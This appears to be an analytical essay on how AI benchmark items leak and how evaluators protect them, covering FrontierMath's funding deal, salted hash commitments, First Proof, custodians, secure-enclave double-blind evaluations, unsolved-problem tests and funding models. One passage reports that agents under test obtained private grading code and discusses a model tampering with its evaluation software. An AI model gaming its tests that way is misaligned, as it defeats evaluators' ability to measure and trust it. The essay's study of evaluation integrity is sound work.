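This kind of leak can't raise the score of the model being tested, which has already finished training, but it could raise the scores of later models. It also usually reveals less than OpenAI's files do, because the evaluator sends the problem statement but not the reference solution. The log would contain the model's own attempt, which may be wrong.

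People on LessWrong disagreed about how likely developers were to search their logs for test items. One commenter put the odds at two to one or better against OpenAI doing it, because of the bad publicity, its employees' discomfort and its internal privacy rules. They had become less confident over time because OpenAI seemed to be in some disorder.

Some developers offer zero-retention terms, under which they promise not to keep the text of requests and answers once they have replied. One commenter said that under OpenAI's version, the company keeps either no logs or only those the law requires, with strict limits on who can read them. An evaluator can't check this from outside, so it still has to trust the developer. But the terms are in writing, and companies that send confidential business data also rely on them, so a developer that broke them would risk losing far more than one evaluator's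 goodwill.

Evaluators can't always opt out of data collection for individual requests. Epstein (2026), a doctor who built *AusClinBench* to test models on Australian clinical rules, keeps 112 of its 142 questions private. Epstein tested 25 of the 28 models through a service that passes requests on to many developers, and told it not to let them collect the data. Epstein ran the other three, all Anthropic models, through an ordinary subscription, which had no such setting for individual requests.

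Epstein asked each question twice, the second time with the text of the rule that determines the answer. If Anthropic stored those requests, it has the private questions and nearly everything it needs to answer them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has trained on them. Epstein notes that testing for contamination would require a canary string or a published hash, which is a short code computed from the private questions.

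Similar accidents can happen inside a developer that has its own copy of a benchmark. When OpenAI runs FrontierMath, it presumably saves the models' attempts, and an employee who later gathers examples of mathematical reasoning for training might include them without realising where they came from. The agreement should therefore cover the attempts as well as the problems.

### Which breaches could come to light

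| What the developer does | Whether outside tests could detect it | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains many times on the exact text | Often, especially if the evaluator planted a signal | A search of the training data |
| Includes a few items once, by accident | Rarely | A search of the training data, if the company still has it |
| Trains on full rewrites of the items | Sometimes, if a planted signal survives | Records of how staff made the data, or an employee |
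| Chooses between model versions by score | No | Logs of test runs, or an employee |
| Buys training problems on the same topics | No | Orders to suppliers, or an employee |
| Uses a method that a researcher remembers from a solution | No | Possibly nothing |

When a developer uses benchmark scores to guide its work on a model, or buys problems similar to the benchmark's, the only records are inside the company. An auditor with a right to see them, or a court, could find a breach. Otherwise, the public depends on an employee who knows what happened, understands that it broke the agreement and is willing to say so. An employee is less likely to come forward if the agreement was only spoken, because someone who has never seen the terms may not realise that anyone has broken them.

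A researcher may draw on a remembered solution without leaving any record. For example, someone at OpenAI could read a FrontierMath solution while checking a failed attempt, then months later suggest training the model on the solution's technique. The researcher may have forgotten where the idea came from, and could honestly deny having used the benchmark. Epoch AI could rule this out only by never letting OpenAI's staff see the solution.

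## Custodians, sealed answers and tests that hide items from developers

Some evaluators keep test items away from developers, or use problems that nobody has solved, because a developer can't misuse a solution it has never seen. An evaluator can also publish a code that fixes its answers in advance, which guards against cheating by the evaluator itself. Outsiders still have to trust somebody under each of these designs.

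| Design | What it proves | Whom outsiders must still trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: a published code that fixes the answers | The answers have not changed since the code appeared | The evaluator, to get the answers right and keep them secret | Checking an answer makes it public |
| Custodian: a third party that holds the items and runs the models | Little by itself, though the custodian can vouch for how it ran the test | The custodian | Staff, computers and a supply of new items |
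| Secure hardware: a sealed computer where model and items meet | Which software handled the two sides' files | The chip makers, and usually the cloud company | Legal work and code review |
| Unsolved problems: a program checks any solution | The solution is correct | Whoever wrote the program or the formal version of the problem | Mathematicians' time, and scores close to zero |

### Fixing the answers in advance

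An evaluator with a secret answer key could change it after seeing the results, to please a sponsor or to hide a mistake. A commitment lets outsiders detect this. It usually relies on SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to find two texts that share a code. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

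1. It joins the answer to a long random string.
2. It computes the SHA-256 code of the two together and publishes the code with a date.
3. It tests the models while keeping the answer and the string secret.
4. It later reveals both, so that anyone can compute the code again and compare.

The random string is necessary because many answers are short numbers, which are easy to guess. If the answer is 48213 and the evaluator publishes the code of that number alone, anyone can find the answer by computing the codes of different numbers until one matches, even though the code can't be reversed. A computer that tries 10 million numbers a second would get through every whole number up to a billion in 100 seconds.

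If the evaluator first adds 32 random characters, each with 16 possible values, the guesser has to get those right too. There are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10²⁴ years. The string should have a fixed length, or the evaluator could cheat by moving the boundary between it and the answer. For example, if the string began with a 7, the evaluator could later claim that the answer was 482137 and that the string started one character later.

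Sealing FrontierMath answers with codes made without a random string would be a mistake, even though many of the answers are too large to find by counting upwards. Epoch AI withheld 53 solutions to problems whose statements OpenAI had. If OpenAI had also had such a code for each answer, it could have checked its models' guesses as often as it liked.

Publishing codes that commit to a benchmark's answers does not hide those answers from a funder that already has them. OpenAI, for example, received 237 of the private solutions to Tiers 1–3 from Epoch AI.

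A commitment also does not show that an answer is right. If Epoch AI had published codes for its answers in 2024, they would still have matched the faulty answers it corrected in 2026. To correct an answer properly, an evaluator has to publish a new commitment with a new date, leave the old one in place and record which scores came before the change. Once it reveals both versions of the answer, mathematicians can judge whether the old one was wrong, and readers can see which companies gained from the correction.

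An evaluator with a holdout set, such as the one for Tier 4, could also commit to its list of held-out problems before testing any model. It could later prove that it hadn't moved problems into or out of the set after seeing the scores.

Publishing a commitment takes almost no effort, but checking it makes the answer public, so the item can no longer be used as a hidden test. *Benchmarking is Broken* therefore proposes revealing only a random sample, chosen using a public source of randomness so that the evaluator can't influence the selection. If an evaluator had secretly altered 29 of 290 answers, a sample of 20 would contain at least one of them about 89% of the time.

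The paper's prototype, PeerBench, also lets reviewers see small random portions of live tests in a format meant to resist copying, such as images. This is weak protection now that AI models can read text in images.

### First Proof, February 2026

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a public trial of sealed answers. It posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers, usually in five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. One of them, Daniel Spielman, complained to Scientific American that people at AI companies wrote almost all the papers about what their models could do, which came across as "a bit of an advertisement". The eleven took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it.

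Abouzaid and colleagues encrypted their solutions on 5 February and released them on 13 February, and they state that the two versions are identical. An encrypted file contains the whole answer in scrambled form, while a SHA-256 code is only a fingerprint of it. An encrypted file can also show that the answer wasn't changed, if outsiders save a copy and later get the key.

Every developer got the questions on the same day, and none got the solutions early, so the test was much fairer to rival developers than FrontierMath. The questions were not completely secret beforehand, because the mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models while choosing which to use. They turned off the setting that shares data for training, but understood that Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30.

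OpenAI ran an unfinished model on all ten questions and posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, at the start of 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged at least five of them probably correct. It had also thought its attempt at the second question was correct, but changed its mind after reading the mathematicians' commentary and other people's analysis. Sealing the answers evidently mattered, since OpenAI might have caught the mistake earlier with a reference solution.

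Sealing the answers could not show how much of the work the model had done. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, or asked it to expand a proof after experts had commented. For some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The company acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that amateurs and outside researchers had also submitted attempts.

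OpenAI also used the questions while its model was still in training. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, called them "the perfect testbed". An early version of the model solved two, and as training went on it solved at least three more, by the company's estimate. Critics of the FrontierMath deal had worried about this kind of repeated testing. OpenAI doesn't say that it changed the training because of the results, but sealed answers couldn't have stopped it from doing so. A developer that employs mathematicians can mark its own attempts without them, though more slowly and with some errors.

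Encrypting the answers also can't hide ideas that are already public. Martin Hairer, who wrote the first question, already had a short sketch of the proof on his home page, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a full proof. The best AI solution to the tenth question was more efficient than Tamara Kolda's, but when she searched for its main idea, she found it in an existing paper.

### Handing the test to a custodian

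In the first batch of problems, First Proof's organisers could vouch for their own answers but not for how anyone had produced an attempt. They ran the tests themselves for a second batch of ten problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe renting a fresh computer for each of four AI systems and giving each 24 hours without human help. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, and at least two expert referees graded each solution. Between them, the systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

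This made the organisers custodians, but the problem statements still reached the developers' servers because the systems sent requests to public models over the internet. That did little harm, because a test that nobody will reuse needs to stay secret only until the models have answered. The organisers published all ten problems within two weeks and would not use them for a later score.

The organisers also had to trust each developer to supply the same model it offered the public, and they couldn't rule out help from earlier publications. Richard Schwartz had based the second problem on a theorem he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his old proof, and several solutions borrowed his wording without citing him.

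Using problems only once is expensive. The second batch alone needed 30 referees, and Abouzaid and colleagues had estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. Ten problems also give a very rough score. In the third batch, in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, two more than the company's entry in the second batch, according to First Proof (2026). The standard error of the difference is

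√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 10)

or about 21 points. The 20-point gain could therefore be due to luck in which problems the organisers chose, although other tests leave little doubt that OpenAI's models had improved. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that uses models from several companies, solved nine of the ten, at a cost of $1,888 against $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a more complete kind of custody, modelled on supervised exams for people. Developers would submit their packaged models to a neutral host, which would run every model in the same sealed environment and keep signed records of the questions and answers. The host could be NIST, a new nonprofit, or MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. At each round, the host would retire and publish some of the questions and write replacements.

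According to *Benchmarking is Broken*, the fairest test would require the custodian to write the questions before the developers released their models, give all the models the same questions at the same time, and never use those questions again. The paper concedes that this would be extremely demanding. Models tested in different rounds would also be hard to compare.

PeerBench makes compromises to get results faster. It scores each new model as soon as it arrives, and it sends the questions to the developer's own computers, where they could leak into later training data. The paper accepts this risk and predicts that scores will become fair as old questions are retired.

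A custodian would have a good deal of power. It would decide which models to test and when, which questions to drop and which answers to correct, and no developer could check its work on live questions. It could leak questions to a company it liked or be careless with them. *Benchmarking is Broken* suggests appointing a board with rotating members from several institutions and publishing statistics on the questions' topics and difficulty. Outsiders could examine the retired questions for bias and might discover an abuse this way, but only after people had relied on the scores.

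PeerBench tries to share this power among many reviewers. It rates each reviewer by how closely their judgements correlate with the final consensus, which could penalise someone who notices an error that everyone else missed. This is a serious weakness for very hard mathematics, where the consensus may well be wrong. Errors in FrontierMath, for example, remained for well over a year.

A custodian could also hold a benchmark in escrow for the developer that paid for it. OpenAI could have funded FrontierMath on the condition that Epoch AI would hand over each problem only after retiring it. OpenAI would still have gotten scores for its finished models, but without a private copy to practise on. This would have suited a developer that mainly wanted an honest measurement, but it would have been much less attractive to one that wanted to test its unfinished models every week.

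### Testing inside secure hardware

Developers are reluctant to hand a custodian their best models because a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are very expensive to produce and easy to copy. But if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations should protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's.

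One possible solution is an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that its owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a model and a set of test questions can meet there:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign reports that nobody else can forge.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It also signs a report of exactly which software it has loaded.
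3. The developer and the evaluator each check that report against the software they agreed to use.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its own code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying numbers, and none that could send data out.

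On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind to use a company's proprietary model and another organisation's secret questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, supplied the software. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on MLCommons questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

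Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the technical report. They acknowledge that some of the code that ran the model was Google's own, and that rewriting it with public components would have been too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of that code or limit it to approved operations, and went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system from its published source and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

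An enclave's protection normally depends on the chip maker and the cloud company not conspiring against its users. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model AVERI was testing. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, so Google couldn't simply read the memory, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the announcement implies. A test on another company's cloud, with code that the evaluator could fully inspect, would be much stronger evidence that developers can't see the questions.

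Enclaves can also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several known kinds of attack, including side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing. Because the signed report identifies the software version, users can refuse to send their files to a version with a known flaw.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing work for the hardware at under 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. The technique has advanced since 2024, when OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small, openly available model from 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. The test used only five rows of data.

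Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a commercial product, but it is one of Google's lighter models and ran on a single graphics processor. The strongest models need many processors working together, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

A test like FrontierMath would raise a further difficulty, because its rules let models look up mathematical papers, while an enclave has to block or tightly restrict outgoing messages so that a web search can't leak the text of a problem. The evaluator could put a copy of the mathematical literature inside the enclave, but the model would then be working under different conditions than it does for customers.

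Secure hardware also can't show that the model in the enclave is the one on sale. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, and a developer could just as easily load a specially tuned model into an enclave. The developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights it used, but customers who reach a model over the internet never see its weights, so they couldn't check them against the commitment.

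OpenAI reported that agents under test obtained private grading code in July 2026, so evaluators have to keep secrets from the models as well as the developers. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model tampered with the software around it, because that software would no longer match the signed report. This may be too optimistic, because by their own description the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so a later change might go undetected. An evaluator would be safer keeping the grading code and answers outside the enclave and grading the responses afterwards.

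### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks have no answers to hide from developers. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. Even in the easiest category, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

A program can mark such questions because some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians searched for decades for three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42, and found them in 2019. Each has 17 digits, but a computer can cube and add them in an instant. Each of the Open Problems likewise asks for a specific mathematical object or procedure, and comes with a program that tests whether a proposed one works. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch's staff test each program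 on variants of the problem with known solutions.

When a checking program accepts a model's solution, it hardly matters what the developer trained on. Nobody was known to have a solution, so the model can't have copied it from the evaluator's files. Outsiders mainly have to trust the checking program, which could contain a mistake. Some of these programs also accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. Epoch AI waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the total on its main chart.

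This design limits which problems an evaluator can set. The collection leans towards number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, because those fields have many problems with checkable answers. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

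FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that Epoch AI announced a little later, avoids part of this difficulty. Models write their arguments in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so Epoch AI can accept either a proof or a disproof. But someone first has to translate each problem into Lean, and a small mistake could turn a famous open question into an easy one. Epoch AI had avoided Lean for Open Problems partly because some of those problems are hard to translate and partly because models might exploit bugs in Lean itself.

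Unsolved problems are also a poor way to measure ordinary progress. In the first official run of FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models scored zero, which doesn't mean they were equally good. In Open Problems, Epoch AI retires each problem once a model solves it and doesn't publish percentage scores. Both benchmarks are very useful for finding out whether AI can produce new mathematics, but they are little help to a customer who wants to know whether a model can handle university mathematics.

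Developers can still prepare for these tests, because the problems are public. A company could collect everything written about the 68 Erdős problems, hire specialists to write training material on the same topics and spend months on the techniques that look most promising. If its next model solved ten of them, the proofs would be real contributions to mathematics, but the score of 15% might greatly overstate how well the model would do on other open problems of the same difficulty.

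A company that buys the checking programs for Open Problems has an extra advantage because it can make easier variants of a problem, have the program mark its model's attempts, and use the marks as rewards in training.

A developer could even create its own secret answer key. It could spend $1 million finding a proof for a single Erdős problem, tell nobody, and train its next model on the proof. If the model then reproduced the proof in the official run for well under the $300 limit, Epoch AI would record a cheap, unaided solution, and readers would badly underestimate what it had cost.

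The reporting rule for buyers of Open Problems' checking programs makes it harder for a developer to hide a solution. But Lean is free and runs on anyone's computer, so a developer that solves an Erdős problem in private doesn't need to report anything. It would have a strong reason to announce the proof, since a rival might publish first, but it might also wait a few weeks to release the result alongside a new model.

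Epoch AI could look for this kind of preparation by also testing models on open problems it hasn't announced and comparing the two scores. At present success rates, this would take far more problems than it has. It would need about 750 in each group to reliably detect that preparation had doubled a score from 3% to 6%.

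## Whether very hard benchmarks can be built without developer money

Even a test of unsolved problems needs mathematicians to choose the problems and write the programs that mark them, and somebody has to pay them. Epoch AI says a benchmark of FrontierMath's quality and size takes substantial resources, and it approached several potential funders before it settled on OpenAI. It hasn't named the others, or said whether they refused, offered too little or asked for something it couldn't accept. The LessWrong user flying buttress suspected that Epoch AI would not have worked on the benchmark without OpenAI's money.

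If that is right, people who object to developer money may in practice be asking for fewer hard benchmarks. But a shortage of other funders wouldn't explain why OpenAI also received the problems. To defend the whole contract as necessary, Epoch AI would have to show both that nobody else would pay and that OpenAI would have refused to pay without getting the problems.

### What a hard benchmark costs

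Epoch AI's list of funders gives no amount for OpenAI's payment. The public estimate that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million to make comes from flying buttress, who used two of Epoch AI's job advertisements. These implied about $100,000 for a project lead, $300 to $1,000 per problem and $2,000 a month for each full-time contributor. The table adds up these costs for the 1,000 problems in the estimate and for the 300 that OpenAI commissioned.

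| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 problems | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Full-time contributors, three months | None | $60,000 (10 people) | $360,000 (60 people) |
| Overhead | None | 30% | 50% |
| Total for 1,000 problems | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2.2 million |
| Total for 300 problems | $190,000 | $403,000 | $1.1 million |

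The high figure is probably too high because it is based on 60 mathematicians working full time, and about 60 is the total number who contributed anything. The low figure leaves out any payment for reviewing the problems and the cost of all Epoch AI employees except the project lead. The cost of 300 problems seems most likely to be near the figure in the middle column, or about $1,300 per problem.

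Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, paid less per item. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, made the test and offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per question, and most questions earned no money, although contributors could be co-authors of the paper. Prizes suit a test made of many short questions, but they would work less well for a problem that takes a specialist several days to write, because few people will do that much work for only a chance of being paid.

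Money alone is also not enough to produce a good benchmark. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a model's scores is expensive but developers know how to do it, while there is no similarly clear method for making a meaningful benchmark at the frontier.

Running a benchmark also costs money. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the four AI systems tested on the ten problems in First Proof's second batch cost $117, $1,014, $3,186 and $4,799, and that renting the computers cost less than $35. Marking the answers took far more effort. The organisers recruited 30 referees, gave each some research money and held a two-day meeting at Harvard. If each referee received $1,000, for example, those payments alone would have been more than three times the cost of the AI systems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that First Proof's organisers have to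 repeat this work for every new system, while a program can mark a FrontierMath answer for almost nothing.

By contrast, the problems in FrontierMath Erdős were nearly free, but testing models on them is expensive. The problems cost so little because Bloom had already catalogued them and contributors to a public library maintained by Google DeepMind had written 50 of the 68 in Lean. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18. According to Epoch AI, the official run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, and all its attempts on these problems, including unofficial ones with larger budgets, cost over $220,000. That total is more than the low estimate for writing 300 FrontierMath problems.

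Even the official figure understates the spending. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that OpenAI had not published the model's prices when they ran the test, so they calculated its spending at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts meant to stop at $300 used $545 to $572. They later corrected the scores.

Costs can also affect the rules of a test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize planned to save money by limiting AI agents to five times as many attempts as people needed.

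Correcting errors also costs money. Epoch AI hasn't published the cost of its 2026 correction of FrontierMath, but it can be roughly estimated. If a specialist needs three hours to check a problem and charges $100 an hour, one review of all 350 problems would cost $105,000, and rewriting the faulty ones would add to that.

Epoch AI's list of payments shows that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and that OpenAI paid for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, the year the benchmark was corrected. The list doesn't describe the audit, but it was presumably part of that correction. If so, OpenAI, which had most of the answers, also helped pay to correct them. This need not have biased the results, since every model's score rose, but it suggests that a benchmark can still depend on its first funder long after launch.

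### Who paid for other hard tests

Several other benchmarks are hard enough to compare with FrontierMath, and their builders have named at least some of their funders.

| Benchmark | Named sources of money or help | Did a developer pay? | What developers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–4 | OpenAI; Nat Friedman for the pilot; Coefficient Giving for improvements | Yes, OpenAI | OpenAI alone got most problems and solutions |
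| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Schmidt Sciences for the pilot; sales of the checking programs | Yes, OpenAI as a customer | Any buyer gets the checking programs |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No outside funder named | None named | The problems are public |
| First Proof, first batch | None | No | Everyone got the questions on the same day |
| First Proof, second batch | Foundations, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | No advance copy |
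| ARC-AGI-3 | Individuals, foundations and AI companies | Yes, several | Public games only; the test set stays hidden |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Not directly | Most questions are public |

First Proof's first batch is the clearest case of a hard test built without developer money, since it had no funding at all. The mathematicians donated their questions. But Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check. For the second batch, the organisers set up a nonprofit so that they could run the tests themselves and recruit referees, and they asked donors to fund it.

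Abouzaid and colleagues sought money from foundations and say they also solicited unrestricted donations from AI companies whose systems they were considering testing. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had donated, and a donation from Google's charitable arm was pending. The companies' donations fund the creation of problems and the assessment of solutions, and none of the money pays the editorial board or the directors. Foundations covered the testing of systems from universities. Problem contributors also agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

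This is still a conflict of interest, because one of the four systems tested was OpenAI's. But the referees didn't know which system had written which solution, and OpenAI had no private copy of the problems beforehand. The organisers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of their preliminary checks because OpenAI offered no terms for it that ruled out keeping the questions.

Free problems may also become harder to get. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert asks whether problem writers should be paid. She writes that mathematicians tend to think of problems as belonging to the community and work for little more than travel and food, but that a business would pay for material this valuable.

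Like First Proof, ARC Prize has moved toward taking money from AI developers. A small, self-funded team ran it in 2024, its first year, including the hidden tests of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize later announced that five AI companies would sponsor ARC-AGI-3, to pay for more and better games, the software that runs them and work with researchers. ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists $100,000 from Google and smaller sums from the developers Nous Research and Prime Intellect. It also shows that ARC Prize's two founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, sit on its board and belong to Ndea, an AI company.

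ARC Prize says that donations do not affect its testing, and that donors have agreed to the same testing policy as everyone else. It has recruited outside academics to audit the process. It keeps the test games private, so sponsors can't practise on them.

A sponsor might still influence the next test. ARC Prize offers some donors places on advisory groups that help set the criteria for future benchmarks, and large donors may be invited to join the board. An AI company with such a seat could argue for the kinds of puzzles its models handle well, without seeing any of the hidden ones. ARC Prize's assurances cover the scoring of models more fully than the design of future tests.

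Some hard tests have been built without any developer money, but most hard tests that need continuing work have taken some. None of the alternatives in the table gave one developer an exclusive copy of the test items.

### What each kind of funder might want

A single developer can decide quickly and may bring useful expertise, as Epoch AI says OpenAI did. Epoch AI also argues that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more impact in the field. That is plausible, since OpenAI's o3 announcement did more than anything else to make FrontierMath famous. But a lone sponsor would prefer a test in a subject where its next model will do well, and no one else involved has a reason to object.

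When several developers pay for a benchmark, their preferences for subjects that favour their own products should partly cancel out. But none would want to pay for a test that makes all their products look unsafe, so a pool of developers may fund tests of mathematical skill more readily than tests of dishonesty, depending largely on who allocates the money.

A foundation has that role in a recent fund for mathematics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic will commit $15 million in money and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI. The foundation will oversee the awards through a proposal process. The fund pays mathematicians to assess AI-produced research, hold workshops and develop standards for review. It doesn't pay for benchmarks, but a test could use the same structure, with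 the foundation choosing the evaluator and the companies learning the questions only when everyone else does.

The companies still have their own interests in this arrangement. OpenAI had published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts nine days earlier, and needs people to read them. The two companies will also supply AI tools and computing to award recipients, who may come to rely on them. The foundation's oversight should, however, prevent a company from quietly rewarding reviewers who like its results.

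An intermediary between the companies and the grantees may not last. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropies. The fund has over $10 million, partly for independent evaluations of AI. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down. The Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, now announces the fund's grantees itself.

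Philanthropists have no model to sell, although some have stakes in AI companies. Coefficient Giving has a practical reason to want accurate measurements. In Epoch AI's annual report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, says that its strategy for AI grants depends heavily on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that it often uses numbers from Epoch AI's research to estimate this. False results would serve even a philanthropist who fears AI badly, though such a philanthropist might prefer tests that produce alarming results.

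The larger worry is dependence on a single donor. The gifts with stated amounts on Epoch AI's list total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving gave about 95% of that. An evaluator funded this way can hardly afford to lose its main donor, though it can easily do without a particular developer's contract.

Governments want to know what AI can do before they regulate it or buy it. Unlike foundations, they can also force companies to cooperate. But a government may want to keep the results secret. Epoch AI tries to take on work it can publish, but says this isn't always possible, for example when it consults for governments on sensitive topics. A government might also be reluctant to publish a test that embarrasses its own country's leading company. None of the named funders of the benchmarks in the table is a government, although Epoch AI has done paid consulting for Britain's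 AI Security Institute.

An evaluator can also earn its own income, but the customers most willing to pay for AI evaluations are the companies being evaluated. LMArena, which grew out of a university project and operates the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its customers include AI developers it ranks. It has a strong reason to keep the ranking honest, because a discredited leaderboard would be worth little to those customers. But it also has a reason to keep large customers content, for instance by letting them test many versions of a model in private, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* said it was already doing before these sales began.

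An evaluator's ownership can also change. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Less than six months earlier, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had published Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which Meta was scored. Most of the questions were already public, but the makers had withheld some to check for contamination, and Meta's rivals now had more reason to ask who at Scale AI could read those. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen the withheld questions. Scale AI had never been entirely independent of developers, since it earned much of its income by selling them data.

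Epoch AI has commercial ties of its own. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, so as not to subsidise its clients, and spends the profits mainly on public research. It also holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. One benchmark score is unlikely to move such a portfolio much, so the holdings are a weaker tie than a contract with a company whose model Epoch AI is about to test.

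### Paying without receiving the items

Developers have repeatedly paid for tests without getting an exclusive copy of the items. OpenAI and Anthropic donated to First Proof, and Google donated to ARC Prize. xAI and Google DeepMind paid Epoch AI to evaluate their models. OpenAI bought the programs that check answers to Open Problems, but not exclusive rights to them. Epoch AI asks buyers to help pay for new problems because each solved one leaves the collection, so OpenAI is in effect helping to fund a benchmark it doesn't own.

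These examples show what a developer still gets for its money:

- It gets a score that customers believe more readily than one it awarded itself.
- It gets a harder test once its models have saturated the old ones.
- It gets some goodwill among mathematicians, whom it may want to hire or consult.

The developer gives up the chance to run the test every week on its unfinished models. An evaluator could restore some of that access by selling every developer a few tests of unfinished models each year and publishing how many each company bought. Critics who fear faster AI development would also object to this, but rival developers would have the same access, and readers could use the published counts to allow for luck in a company's best score.

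The examples don't prove that OpenAI would have accepted such terms in 2024. Most of them date from after FrontierMath had shown how much publicity a hard test could bring. It is also unclear whether Epoch AI asked for them. When a LessWrong commenter asked whether Epoch AI could have kept FrontierMath private, an employee who had not been in the negotiations wasn't sure, but inferred from Besiroglu's apology that Epoch AI could have won better terms on openness.

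A developer might have an economic reason to insist on exclusive access. Suppose a benchmark costs $600,000 to build, and honest public scores are worth $300,000 to each of four developers. Together they value the scores at twice the cost of the benchmark, but none will pay for it alone, and each would like the other three to pay. If a private copy is worth a further $400,000 to one of them, that company will pay the whole $600,000. An exclusive contract is therefore the easiest to sign, even when the four could each have paid $150,000 for a test that none of them held. Somebody has to bring the four together, and a foundation may do this better than a small evaluator in a hurry.

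Epoch AI could have asked another developer, Anthropic, for funding. Its list includes a small pilot for a new benchmark that Anthropic paid for in 2024, the year Epoch AI built FrontierMath.

Epoch AI may also have had enough money of its own. It says it raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and spent $5 million, 70% more. That implies it raised about $7.4 million and spent about $2.9 million in 2024. Some of the $7.4 million may have come from OpenAI, but Coefficient Giving alone gave $4.1 million for general support in April 2024. Even at the high estimate, 300 problems would have cost a little over a quarter of that grant.

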